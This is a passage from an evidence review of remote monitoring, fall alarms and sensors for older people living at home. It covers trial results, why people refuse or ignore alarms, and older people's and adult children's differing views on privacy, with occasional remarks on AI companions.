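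A Canadian trial tested sensors that alert a family member, much like the arrangement the woman with the rug wanted to avoid. *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay* (Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues, 2025) reports on 313 pairs, each made up of an older person who received home care and a relative or friend who looked after them. One pair in three was given monitoring equipment, chosen from motion and door sensors, cameras, pressure mats, fall pendants and a medication sensor. The carer received a text, email or phone call when something unusual happened, and health workers heard about it only if the carer told them.

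The researchers counted how many people moved into long-term care within a year or were in hospital waiting for a place there. In Ontario, this happened to 10 of the 60 monitored people (17%) and 27 of the 114 under usual care (24%). The hazard ratio was 0.7, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.4. In Nova Scotia, the ratio was 1.1, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7, so monitoring could have prevented most moves or more than tripled their rate. Similar proportions of people died with and without monitoring (10% and 9% in Ontario, 18% and 17% in Nova Scotia).

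Donelle and colleagues call some of the trends promising, but the Ontario result is based on 37 events, and the other province's result went slightly the other way. The researchers had aimed for 480 pairs, and the pandemic then shortened the period they could use. The Ontario setting was also unusual for remote monitoring, because more than 80% of the carers lived with the person they looked after. A carer in the next room learns little from an alert that the person has spent a long time in the bathroom.

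Averaging the care-home ratios from ATTILA, the Whole System Demonstrator and the two Canadian provinces, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a rough combined ratio of about 0.86, with an interval from roughly 0.68 to 1.08. This figure is only a guide, because the trials differed in equipment, participants and length, and ATTILA provides about two-thirds of the weight. On this evidence, extra monitoring may delay some moves into care and is unlikely to increase the total number by much, though it could still hasten the move for some people while delaying it for others.

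### Whether monitoring can hasten a move

In ATTILA, the reasons for moving differed between the two groups. Loss of everyday abilities accounted for 14 moves with the full package and 29 with basic equipment, and wandering accounted for 5 and 13 respectively. But concerns about safety at home accounted for 12 moves with the full package and 4 with basic equipment. Howard and colleagues might have expected the opposite, since the extra devices were meant to make the home safer.

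One suggestion is that the full package may have made people more aware of dangers and so shortened the time that some could live independently. For example, a door sensor might report that a woman has gone outside at 2am three times in a fortnight. She may have been going out to call the cat in for years, but the alerts could lead her daughter to start looking at care homes. An AI companion could supply much more of this kind of information, because people would also tell it about burnt saucepans and forgotten tablets.

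This idea rests on only 16 safety-related moves, 12 in one group and 4 in the other. If the equipment made no difference, each move would be about equally likely to come from either group. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, though the published P-value is lower, at 0.043. If one of the 12 had been in the other group, the 8% would become 21%. Safety was also one of several reasons for moving that the researchers compared.

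Reasons for moving also overlap. If a man with dementia leaves a pan on the stove until it catches fire, his family could say that he moved because he could no longer cook or because he was not safe. Monitoring might change which reason they give without changing when he moves. Together, lost abilities, wandering and safety concerns led to 31 moves with the full package and 46 with basic equipment, so the increase in one reason was smaller than the combined decrease in the other two. The equipment may also have helped some people stay at home long enough for safety to become the problem.

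Poor matching of devices to needs makes the result even harder to interpret. Howard and colleagues found that staff often recommended equipment that did not follow closely from the needs assessment, which they call a potential major limitation. A badly chosen sensor may report harmless events and miss the real danger. Some of the 12 people may therefore have moved because their equipment did not make them safer, rather than because it made their families more worried. Better matching might have prevented those moves. But the trial used the equipment as English social services ordinarily provide it, so its results are a fair guide to what a family there would have received.

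Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, compared the carers of people in the two ATTILA groups after 12 and 24 weeks. They found no difference in anxiety, depression or the burden of caring, either overall or among carers who lived with the person. This counts somewhat against the idea that the full package made families more worried in general, but it doesn't rule out that a few families became much more worried. Many moves into care must also have come after the first six months. The researchers did not analyse that later period because about half of the carers' data was missing by the end of the second year.

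The Canadian trial suggests something similar about hospital use. In Nova Scotia, monitored people averaged 0.3 hospital stays in the year before they joined and 0.6 in the year after. Their emergency visits rose from 0.9 to 1.5. Donelle and colleagues think carers who could watch over a relative may have noticed that she needed more care. They also mention a shortage of family doctors, and a local rule that gives people in hospital priority for a care-home place, which may lead families to use the hospital to get a place sooner.

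The comparison with usual care weakens the case against monitoring here. In Nova Scotia, hospital stays also rose among people without monitoring, from 0.3 to 0.5, so most of the increase among monitored people had some other cause. Only the rise in emergency visits looks specific to monitoring, and it comes from only 34 people. In Ontario, the share of monitored people who visited an emergency department fell from 84% to 65%, while the share in the other group changed much less.

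So it is plausible, but unproven, that monitoring hastens some moves into care. If the whole difference in ATTILA were real, the full package would lead to about three extra safety-related moves for every 100 people, while preventing a larger number of moves for other reasons. A count of moves can't show whether those three did harm. Moving to a care home might benefit someone who had been leaving the gas on, but it would not benefit someone who had only been calling the cat. To find out, researchers would need to record which alerts came before each move, who read them, and whether the person wanted to go.

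### How people felt about their lives

A device that prevents no hospital stays could still be worth having if it makes someone feel safer, but it could also make life at home less pleasant. In ATTILA, people with the full package had 0.105 fewer QALYs over two years than people with basic equipment, based on their own ratings of their health (interval 0.007 to 0.204 fewer). That is equivalent to losing about 38 days of full health. Howard and colleagues think that greater awareness of danger might explain this too. In interviews, some people with dementia and some carers described the equipment as disruptive.

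However, the loss may not be real. Many participants had stopped filling in the questionnaires, and people with dementia who can still complete one after two years are unlikely to be typical. The calculation also did not adjust for differences between the groups at the start. When the researchers compared changes in ratings since the start, they found no clear difference between the groups. Carers' ratings on the participants' behalf showed no clear difference either, but a carer may not notice that a parent dislikes being watched, or may be too relieved to mind.

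The full package cost £322 per person, compared with £214 for the basic equipment. Total spending on health and social care was £909 lower with the full package, but the interval runs from £5,336 lower to £3,345 higher. The trial therefore gives a council no good financial reason to buy the extra devices, although the equipment itself would add little to its costs.

An Australian trial had a more encouraging result. Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, randomly assigned 195 home-care clients in Queensland to have sensors installed or to carry on as before. Those included in the analysis had an average age of 82. Software used the first 21 days of data to learn how each person normally moved about, washed, dressed and prepared meals. The person, their family and the care provider could all see the results. If someone's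 activity looked unexpected for two days in a row, the provider was meant to phone them or email their case manager.

The main measure was a questionnaire about aspects of life that social care can affect, such as safety, dignity and contact with other people. Its scale runs from −0.17 to 1. At six months the monitored group averaged 0.882 and the others 0.837, a difference of 0.045 (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.089). At 12 months the difference was 0.031 (−0.014 to 0.076) and no longer statistically significant. General health, everyday abilities and depression did not differ clearly between the groups at either point.

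Lu and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not last, and suggest that the pandemic may have hidden a longer-term effect. Their figures don't establish that the improvement faded. A test of whether the difference between the groups had changed from six to 12 months gave P = 0.59, so the change could easily be due to chance. Across both periods combined, the monitored group did better (P = 0.04). The data fit a small benefit that lasted all year about as well as one that disappeared, and they don't rule out that there was never a benefit.

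Even a small benefit is uncertain. Participants knew whether they had the sensors, which may have affected their answers. The analysis included only 130 of the 195 people, after withdrawals and the exclusion of surveys because of their timing or the pandemic. People with missing surveys had been in worse health or less independent at the start. The difference at six months was about half the size the trial was designed to detect.

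If the benefit was real, it may have come from contact with people rather than from the sensors. The care providers' logs cover 73 participants and record 284 decisions to get in touch, about half by contacting the participant directly and half through a case manager. A phone call from someone who has noticed that a participant is not cooking also provides company. Davies and colleagues found no similar benefit among carers in ATTILA, but they measured the carers' own wellbeing. A fair test of the Australian system would give the comparison group the same number of friendly phone calls at random times.

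After a year with the sensors, participants in the Berlin study were more afraid of falling, felt more stress and had less social support than before. Nobody asked the matched group these questions, so we can't tell whether the sensors caused these changes. The participants were 82 on average and had just lived through a year of the pandemic, so their answers would probably have got worse even without the sensors. About the same share had fallen in the year with the equipment (37%) as in the year before (35%).

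### What a basic alarm already does

In both English trials, people in the comparison group could have a pendant alarm, so the trials measured what extra equipment adds to a basic alarm. A result close to zero therefore does not show that alarms are useless. If a pendant already brings help to most people who fall and can press it, a fall detector or motion sensor can add little. Howard and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their result. They also suggest that providers may not have supported the more complicated equipment well enough, or matched it closely enough to people's needs.

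Counts of hospital stays can also miss an alarm's most direct effect, which is to shorten the wait for help after a fall. A woman who gets help 20 minutes after breaking her hip and a woman who lies on the floor all night both count as one hospital stay, but the second will have been cold, thirsty and frightened for hours, and may take longer to recover. None of these trials includes the length of that wait in its main results.

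There is also little reason to expect an alarm to prevent falls. In ATTILA, 86 people with the full package and 88 with basic equipment had a serious incident involving a fall. *A Systematic Review of Remote Patient Monitoring for Falls in Older Adults* (Obi, Akamike and Lapointe-Shaw, 2026) found that effects on fall rates varied with the type of monitoring and the setting. It also found signs of fewer hospital stays and emergency visits, but too few trials to be sure.

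One small trial did find fewer falls, with a device that acts before anyone is hurt. A floor sensor by the bed switched on a night light when someone got up, and the system was also connected to a remote care service. The German medical magazine KVH Journal reports that a 2023 Cochrane review of fall prevention at home found no other sensor trial. Among the 96 participants, the share who fell was 46% lower with the light (interval 17% to 65% lower). The evidence is very uncertain because the trial was small and open to bias. But a light can help someone reach the bathroom without alerting her family that she got up, so a device like this largely avoids the conflict between safety and privacy.

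A German trial called INES should give a better answer about alarms. *The INES study protocol* (Rehse, Hasemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an emergency call system, with sensors that detect falls and call for help automatically, in people aged 70 or over who are at risk of falling. The researchers planned to recruit 444 people who already had a standard alarm and 1,226 who had none, and to randomise each group separately. This will show what automatic detection adds to a pendant and also, as the English trials could not, what the whole system does for people who had no alarm.

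The main outcome in INES is the number of days people spend in hospital after an emergency admission. This measure suits an alarm better than a count of admissions would, because faster help might shorten a stay that it could not prevent. The participants will have the system for 21 months, longer than in the Canadian, Australian or Berlin studies. OFFIS's *INES Effiziente Einleitung von Notfallinterventionen mit Hilfe intelligenter Notfallerkennungssysteme*, a project page from the research institute that handles the trial's data, lists 1,832 participants and a project end date of 30 September 2026. No results appear to have come out by early December.

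## How monitoring is used, ignored and abandoned at home

Monitoring can protect people only if they accept the equipment, keep it working and get a useful response when it sends an alert. Researchers studying its use in people's homes have found plenty of poor use, which may be one reason the trials showed such modest effects. Some of it comes from bad equipment or bad explanations, but some comes from people who knew what a device was for and preferred to manage without it.

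### Who answers the alerts

*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent count of alerts. The researchers put sensors in the homes of 48 people in the north-western United States who had low incomes and at least two long-term illnesses. Their average age was 76, and nearly all lived alone. Monitoring lasted six months for 46 of them, five months for one and four months for the other.

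Motion and door sensors set off an alert when someone's routine changed. A "Homebody" alert, for example, could mean that nobody had used the front door for 48 hours. Five other types covered eating, bathing, daytime rest and sleep. The system first emailed the participant and, after an hour without an answer, sent a text message. It then emailed and texted a relative or friend the participant had named. If that person did not answer either, a community health worker (a local person who helps others look after their health) phoned the participant and could bring in a nurse.

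The system sent 4,719 alerts, or about 3.8 per person per week. That is a high rate, given that the software held back repeats of the same type within a week, which should have limited each person to about six a week. The rules apparently flagged much of ordinary life as a change worth reporting. Health workers contacted participants 1,060 times and intervened 72 times, or about 22 contacts and 1.5 interventions per hundred alerts. At these rates, a service monitoring all 48 homes at once would receive about 37 alerts and make eight contacts each working day, and would intervene about three times a week.

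Community health workers typically listened or advised people to drink more and rest, while nurses typically advised them to take their medicines or check their blood sugar. Nurses told someone to call a doctor the same day six times and recommended urgent care about five times, so roughly one alert in 430 concerned something urgent. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the 72 interventions kept anyone well.

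Participants answered 74 of the emails (1.57%) and another 368 alerts (7.8%) after a text message. Their relatives and friends answered 358 (7.6%). Health workers dealt with at least 3,698 (78%), so most alerts got a response only because the study paid people to give one. The system delivered alerts only from nine to six on weekdays, so a bad night on Friday did not lead to an alert until Monday morning. Health workers usually took more than five hours to answer. The researchers had told participants not to rely on the system in an emergency.

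Ignoring the emails was often sensible. Fritz and colleagues judged that 93% of alerts needed no action, and some participants thought the system had misread their movements. An unanswered email could also lead to a phone call from a health worker, which participants preferred to any automatic message. Several saved the study's number so that they would not mistake its calls for a scam. The 33 people who rated how likely they were to recommend the system gave it an average of 8.7 out of 10, though 15 others gave no rating. Participants most valued contact with a nurse or health worker.

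The lack of an alert could mislead people too. One participant took it as a sign that she was well, although she had symptoms and the researchers had warned everyone not to read it that way. Another wanted the system to stop alerting the person named as a contact, and wrote, "I don't want to alarm her!" The woman who fell over her rug made a similar request, but unlike her, this participant also thought the alerts were wrong.

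A service can reduce the number of contacts by waiting longer before it acts. In the Australian trial by Lu and colleagues, care providers waited for two unexpected days in a row and logged about four decisions per person to make contact over a year. The American health workers made about 22 contacts per person in six months. The Australian providers did not have to keep complete logs, so their true number was probably higher. Neither team reports how many real problems its system missed, and a service would need to know that to choose between the two approaches.

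At the American rate, a council that monitored 500 homes would have to handle about 380 alerts each working day, or else leave most of this work to families. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, studied three English councils that use home sensors, and interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 relatives or other informal carers and three users. In one council, long-term monitoring depended entirely on relatives and friends, and a member of staff feared that some would become exhausted and stop.

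The sensors changed relatives' caring work more than they reduced it. One relative no longer had to phone just to check that all was well, and spent the time on housing and medical appointments instead. A son noticed on his app that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes. When he rang, she said she had opened it to see who was passing, and he told her not to. "She is lonely, that's the problem," he said. His intervention is hard to count as a gain in safety, and she may have lost something she enjoyed.

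### Refusal, withdrawal, non-use and removal

People often use "abandonment" for several different events. Someone may refuse equipment before it is installed, or accept it and later withdraw from the study or service. Non-use means keeping the equipment but not wearing it, pressing it or answering its alerts. Removal means unplugging it or taking it down, which a visitor or relative can do as well as the person it monitors. Treating these events as the same can make people seem to dislike the equipment more than they do.

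In the study by Fritz and colleagues, 15 of the 63 people who consented later withdrew, 14 of them before getting any sensors. Seven withdrew because an internet provider asked them too many personal and financial questions when they applied for a free connection, so the researchers began supplying their own wireless hotspots. Others thought the system too invasive, or did not want calls from unknown numbers. Only one of the 49 people who had sensors installed withdrew, a retention rate of 98%. A council should not expect to keep as many of its users, because the participants had come to a presentation and liked the idea, and they got a $50 gift card at the end.

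The Australian figures are harder to interpret. The researchers assessed 1,086 clients of three care providers, and 195 consented. The other 891 include people who refused and people the trial excluded, such as those who had severe cognitive impairment or would not leave their electricity on overnight. Of the 195 who consented, 56 later withdrew and the researchers lost contact with nine. But 97 of the 195 were in the comparison group and had no sensors, so some people may have withdrawn because they were tired of questionnaires rather than monitoring.

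People also leave long studies because they move into care or die. Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues (2023), in *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms*, followed 278 people with dementia in Norway and their carers. Within two years 196 pairs had left the study, only 32 of them by withdrawing consent. In 125 cases the person with dementia had moved into an institution, and in 19 they had died.

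Removal is the least well counted of the four. Staff and relatives told Wherton and colleagues about users who unplugged the central unit or took sensors down, and an installer recalled people who said, "no, take it away". Sensors also fell off walls, ran out of battery or lost their internet connection. A sensor stops sending data whether someone has deliberately unplugged it or its battery is flat, so staff have to phone or visit to find out if there is a fault or the user objects.

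Some people never get a clear chance to refuse monitoring. One family told a grandmother with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property", because they thought the real purpose would confuse and frustrate her. She would count as having accepted monitoring, although she had accepted the sensors only as property alarms.

Surveys of users can miss abandonment. Pemberton, Carter and Mehandjiev (2026), in *Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System*, analysed a British trial in which relatives used an app to follow an older person's movements around the house. The system consisted of motion-sensing plugs and a speaker with a voice assistant. Of 393 participants, 91 answered a survey after about six months. Many of them liked the system, mostly because it gave them or their families peace of mind, although one complained of a call button that had never worked. The other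 302 may have been just as content, or may have stopped using the system long before the survey.

### Why people turned telecare down

In the Whole System Demonstrator, the large English programme, staff visited 9,214 people who had already agreed to discuss the equipment at home, and 3,384 of them (37%) did not join. *Exploring barriers to participation and adoption of telehealth and telecare* (Sanders, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) examines why, using interviews with 19 people who had said no and three who had joined and then withdrawn. Staff had offered telecare to four of the 22 and vital-sign monitoring to the rest.

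People raised privacy less often than the researchers had expected. More often, they saw the equipment as being for the very old or very ill, and did not want to be in that group. A man of 85 told a visiting staff member that he would "feel more crippled". A woman of 61 with diabetes, who also looked after her mother and grandchildren, thought that having to test her blood every day for the machine would give her less control over her life.

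Some of these people had good reasons for refusing or giving up the equipment. One man was blind and had found ways to check his own blood sugar and blood pressure. The new equipment worked through the television, so his wife would have had to enter the readings for him, and a device sold as a way to stay independent would have made him less independent. Another man was discharged by his specialists after he joined. He then got faulty readings, which caused him a lot of stress, and he withdrew.

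Others turned down the equipment because they misunderstood what it involved. Several believed they would have to type or know how to use the internet, but the equipment required neither. After the home visit, one person asked the interviewer what the technology was. Staff sometimes had to make eight or nine of these visits in a day, and one said she often met blank faces. In the London borough of Newham, where many people's first language is not English, the equipment worked only in English.

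Sanders and colleagues phoned 61 people who did not join the programme. Forty-two of them declined a full interview, and 36 of this group have a recorded reason for not joining. Eleven did not need or want the equipment, eight had not understood it, eight were too ill or cared for someone who was, six had personal reasons such as a death in the family, and three thought the trial too disruptive. The eight who had not understood the equipment, roughly one in five, might have decided differently after a better explanation. Misunderstanding does not seem to account for most of the refusals, though the numbers are small and people who refuse a trial but still talk to its researchers may not be typical.

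### Alarms that nobody pressed

Many people who have a pendant alarm or a call bell do not use it when they fall. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (2008), Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people in and around Cambridge, all over 90, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, a total of 265 times. In 143 of these falls, the person was alone and could not get up. They had some kind of call alarm in 141 of those falls, but did not use it in 113 of the 141 (80%).

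That figure includes care homes, where residents had a call bell in the room and staff would often find them soon after a fall. In people's own homes and in sheltered housing, the alarm went unused in 51 of 75 such falls (68%). The consequences there were worse, and by the study's counts about 31 of those 51 falls left the person on the floor for an hour or more. In the 24 falls where people used the alarm, nobody is known to have waited that long, though in one case the time was uncertain.

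Differences between the people who pressed their alarm and those who did not probably explain part of this gap. Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that clearly predicted an hour or more on the floor, and people who can remember their alarm are also better at getting help in other ways. But the gap is so wide that pressing the alarm must have shortened the wait for some people.

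Fleming and Brayne asked people why they had not called for help, and the circumstances varied widely. One person had taken the pendant off at bedtime, left it on the bedside table and fallen out of reach of it. They lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard them through the doorbell intercom. Another pressed the pendant, but it did not work because of a power cut the day before. A third fell on the pavement and assumed the alarm would not work outdoors.

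Other people wore a working alarm but chose not to press it. One wanted to get up unaided and managed it after a long time, explaining, "It makes me annoyed if I have to have help." A woman who had fallen in the bathroom feared that pressing the button would mean going to hospital, so she spent 15 minutes shuffling to the sitting room, where she could pull herself up on an armchair.

These falls happened more than 20 years ago, but newer studies suggest that non-use remains common, at least among people with dementia. In the Norwegian study, 51 of the 82 people still taking part after two years had an alarm at home. Carers said 12 of these alarms (23.5%) were not in use, compared with 17.7% a year earlier. The rise could be due to chance, and the group had changed as people died or moved into care.

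Interviews by Puaschitz and colleagues suggest that the true figure is higher. Of the people they asked, 54% did not know they had an alarm and 46% were not wearing it. These percentages match seven and six people out of 13, so the group seems to have been small. One person with dementia said there was no alarm in the house, then remembered it and asked where it was. It was hanging from a violin on the living-room wall. Norwegian users generally pay about €25 to €35 a month for an alarm until they cancel or die.

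People also forget about alarms that they keep nearby. In an interview for *Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?*, a woman with dementia described a fall in which she forgot that she had an alarm but remembered to phone her daughter, who was shopping round the corner. Other people in the study had put noisy devices in drawers and then forgotten about them.

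Building sensors into clothing does not solve the problem of getting people to wear them. *Implementation difficulties and solutions for a smart-clothes assisted home nursing care program* describes a vest that older people with dementia or a broken hip were supposed to wear day and night. Seven did not wear it at night. After a nurse explained why it mattered, two agreed and five still refused. Eight people also set off the silent emergency button by accident, 36 times in all.

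Many people like their alarms. One user in *It is very convenient when it works* said, "I don't want to be without it", and another was pleased that a version with satellite tracking let them call for help from anywhere in the city. People seem to keep a device when they notice what it does for them. According to *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, a study of older people in China, people who accept equipment on the advice of experts or family still give it up if it has no obvious advantage over what they did before. This is a problem for alarms, because an owner may go years without a fall.

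### Inside nine households

Interviews depend on memory, so they are a poor guide to how people with dementia use equipment. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) draws on direct observation instead. Lariviere made 60 visits to nine households in ATTILA, the English dementia trial that found no clear benefit from a fuller package of equipment, and spent 208 hours with ten people with dementia and their ten carers. The researchers chose the households for variety, so the study can show how people use equipment but not how often. ATTILA had also excluded people who had already failed to use such equipment, so non-use is probably more common in ordinary services.

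Violet Draper (all the names are pseudonyms) had mild dementia and lived alone in a village. Her son Thomas visited for up to six hours a day. She had fallen several times, and the council gave her a pendant that was supposed to detect falls automatically, with a button as a back-up. About 12 weeks later she fell again and the pendant did not go off. Violet decided not to press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Thomas said she also often forgot to wear the pendant, or took it off in the evening.

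Thomas asked for a detector that Violet could wear on her wrist, and began reminding her every day to "press the button" if she fell. Lariviere saw her grumble and then nod. Shortly before Christmas, Violet had a bad fall and broke her leg. The wrist detector missed the fall, but she remembered to press the button, and the alarm reached the emergency responders and her son.

The automatic detection had failed twice, and the alarm worked because Violet's son, who was there most of the day, had spent months drilling her. In a call centre's records, this would still look like a success for the fall detector. It is also hard to say how far Violet changed her mind. She may have come to think that a broken leg was worth bothering someone about, or she may have done what she had heard every day for weeks. Either way, her decision not to call for help after one fall was a poor guide to what she would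 want after a worse one.

Equipment could also be useful when it looked abandoned. Sam Brown, who had mild cognitive impairment, had a motion sensor by the front door that played his daughter's voice reminding him to lock up. It went off whenever anyone fetched their shoes, and the rest of the family got sick of it. Sam switched off the recording but left the device in place, and seeing it still reminded him to lock the door, although anyone checking the data would have recorded it as unused.

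In other households the equipment replaced some of the care relatives had given. Arthur Clyde's son used to visit at weekends to make sure his father had heated up and eaten his meals. Once Arthur had a fall detector, his son visited less and asked about the meals by phone. The detector reassured the son, but it could not monitor whether Arthur had eaten, and Arthur, who had moderate dementia, might not remember.

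Lauren Smith lived in another county and followed her father's movements on a tablet. According to the app, he was often up and about, which reassured her, but Lariviere rarely saw him leave his chair. On the fifth visit, Lariviere and Lauren watched the dog jump onto the couch in front of the motion sensor. He asked whether she might have been monitoring the dog, and she could no longer be sure that the movements were her father's.

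Sometimes the equipment, or the worry behind it, interfered with the person's daily life. William Anansi had a satellite tracker that his daughter hoped would let him go out when he liked. One day he went out for lunch without telling her. The call centre traced him to a nearby market where he often went for Caribbean food, and she phoned repeatedly until he answered, then told him to come home. Without the tracker she might have worried more, or called the police, but she also might not have known he was out.

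Lillian Campbell, who had severe dementia, tore out the cable of the sensor under her mattress. This may have been an objection to being monitored, but her son, who lived upstairs, still watched her rooms on a screen through security cameras he had bought.

### When non-use is a failure and when it is a choice

Non-use is a design failure when someone wanted the help a device offers and could not get it. The dead pendant after the power cut and the call button that never worked are clear examples. Forgetting to use a device is also a design failure if the service gave a device that depends on memory to someone who is losing theirs. That person has not rejected the device, and firmer reminders will work only if someone like Thomas Draper is there to give them.

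Councils may make this mistake fairly often. In *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, Curnow, Rush and colleagues (2021) looked at the equipment that 451 ATTILA participants received, and concluded that living arrangements and support from carers influenced it more than risk or memory did. Their results are more mixed. People at high risk of accidents were the most likely to get fall detectors, for example, and wandering risk was related to seven types of equipment. But pendants went most often to people whose carers lived elsewhere. These people most need an alarm, but they also have nobody in the house to remind them to press it.

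Not using a device is a choice when the person knows what it does, could use it and decides not to. The person over 90 who wanted to get up unaided made such a choice, as did the five people who would not wear the vest at night, assuming that they had understood the nurse. In these cases the service has no fault to fix, though it can ask again later, as circumstances change.

Many cases fall between the two because people base their choice on a false belief or on something the service could change. Those who turned down telecare because they thought they would have to type needed a better explanation. The woman who feared hospital understood the alarm, since most of the real emergencies in the Berlin study did end there. She needed a way to ask for help getting up off the floor without risking a hospital admission. If a service could promise her that and she still did not press the alarm,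 it would be much clearer that she preferred to manage alone.

An AI companion that listens all the time would avoid several of these failures. Nobody would have to wear it, reach it or remember it, and it could have sent help to many of the people in Cambridge who lay on the floor for an hour or more. But if it had reported every fall in which someone at home or in sheltered housing didn't use their alarm, about two in five of those reports would have been for people who, as far as anyone knows, did not face a long wait. Some of them had decided against calling for help and managed without it. They could refuse help from a pendant alarm by not pressing the button, but they would have to tell a companion that they didn't want help, and it would have to act on that refusal.

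## What older people and their families say they want

In interviews and surveys, most older people do not object to monitoring itself. Many would accept a call for help after a serious fall and would let a doctor see their health data. They are less willing to let relatives follow their daily lives, and their adult children tend to want more monitoring than they do.

### Mothers and their adult children

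Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who lived alone, received home-delivered meals, and had several long-term illnesses but no sign of cognitive decline. For ten of the women, they also interviewed an adult child and compared the mother's answers with the child's. Berridge interviewed everyone separately, so a mother could say things she might not say in front of her child.

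The interviews covered a tracker that shows where someone goes outside the home, sensors that record activity indoors, and a web camera that runs all day. For each device, Berridge told a story about a fictional woman called Theresa and asked people what they thought of it for themselves or for their mother. She also showed them cards with words such as "safety", "privacy" and "independence", and asked how the device would affect each. The table shows how many would consider using each device, now or later.

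| Device | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Indoor sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In every pair that disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother was against. The totals therefore imply that six pairs disagreed about cameras, three about sensors and one about tracking. With so few people, only the difference over cameras is hard to attribute to chance.

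The children were also poor at predicting their mothers' reactions. All ten thought their mother would not understand what the devices did, but after a short description every mother could explain what information each device collected, who would get it and how. Seven children told Berridge it was not important that their mother fully understood what the technology did. Nine were confident they could persuade her to accept monitoring, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

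The test of understanding was fairly easy, because the researchers had refined their descriptions in pilot interviews and the meals service invited only women able to manage an hour-long interview. A mother who can explain what a camera does may still not foresee what her family could learn from a year of footage. But the children underestimated how well their mothers understood the basics, and children who expect their mother not to understand have little reason to ask her.

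One mother said that sensors would make Theresa feel as if the Gestapo were checking on her. Her daughter predicted, "She wouldn't mind any of it." Three children were already thinking of installing a camera, and all three said it would not affect their mother's privacy. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

Older parents and their adult children defined privacy in much the same way, as not being watched and not having others know their business, but they disagreed about how much privacy a device would take away. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge and colleagues, 2022) points out that the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parents and children. For example, a camera may relieve a daughter's worry but reduce her mother's privacy.

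Ten pairs is a small sample, but Berridge and Wetle cite a larger study with a similar finding. In that study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers, the carers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control, family, safety and being a burden. This shows that a relative's confident account of what someone wants can be wrong. It doesn't show that families always put safety first, since the carers underestimated how much the person cared about safety too.

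Some adult children are more cautious about monitoring. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025) reports on interviews with adults without siblings who look after their parents from a distance. Some saw no need to protect privacy between relatives, but many thought a parent's wishes should come before everything else. One said that so much monitoring would be like "being in a boarding school, all controlled".

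### What people object to

The strongest objection is to being seen. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey and group discussions with 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York region between 2018 and 2022. Nobody wanted their children to see them undressed, and the early groups reacted so badly to any sensor that could form an image of the body, even a thermal one, that the engineers switched to radio sensors that produce no images.

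Cameras can make the person watching uncomfortable too. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* (2025), a man who had put a camera in his mother's room to check on her condition disliked seeing her change her clothes. Another participant's father had mild cognitive impairment, and the camera their community installed to stop him from getting lost also recorded the rest of the family in their living room.

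There is less evidence about how older people feel about being recorded by a microphone, because most of these systems did not record sound. Parkinson, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury*, interviewed six British patients and six of their relatives and friends after six months with motion, door and bed sensors. They found that people accepted the system partly because it recorded neither video nor sound. "Once I knew there were no cameras, I was fine," said a woman of 67. An AI companion without a camera would have met her concern about cameras, but it would still need a microphone.

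People also fear being judged for what they do. One of the mothers Berridge interviewed imagined a camera catching her taking forbidden food from the fridge. Most of the mothers worried about the privacy of romantic relationships. One, who said at the end of the interview that she was in love herself, objected that Theresa's family might think Theresa was crazy for being in love at her age, perhaps with another woman.

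In the New York discussions, people feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their home. This fear is reasonable. In ATTILA, an English dementia trial, more people with the full package of equipment moved into care because of safety concerns, although that difference may have been due to chance.

Not wanting to be a burden can lead people to refuse monitoring or to accept it. Some of the older people interviewed in Changsha hid their falls to spare their children worry. A 79-year-old man in the brain-injury study complained about "all this spying" but kept the sensors, partly because they reassured his family. The New York participants saw that monitoring can also create work for relatives. When the 67-year-old woman went away for a week, her daughter kept getting phone alerts that nobody was moving about the house.

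Finally, people want to control who knows what, and when. The New York participants insisted on being able to switch monitoring off, for their visitors' sake as well as their own. Someone may be happy for a doctor to know something but want to decide for herself whether her son knows it too.

### Doctors, relatives and everyone else

Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed people about who they would be comfortable sharing information with, and under what conditions, if they had sensors in their home. For regular sharing, 80% were comfortable with a healthcare provider and 71% with family. Fewer than 60% were comfortable with paid carers, a monitoring company, friends or neighbours.

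When people imagined being ill or recovering, the odds of being comfortable with paid carers were 67% higher, and with a monitoring company 34% higher. Comfort with healthcare providers and family hardly changed. People would also accept more equipment when ill. The odds of agreeing to several sensors in the bedroom were 3.7 times as high as when they were healthy. Settings that suit someone just out of hospital may therefore be too intrusive a few months later.

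Most of these respondents had a college degree (78%) and only 19% lived alone, so they differ from many of the people to whom services offer monitoring. They were also answering about sensor data, and someone who would let a nurse see how often she gets up at night has not thereby agreed to let the nurse read what she told her AI companion about her marriage.

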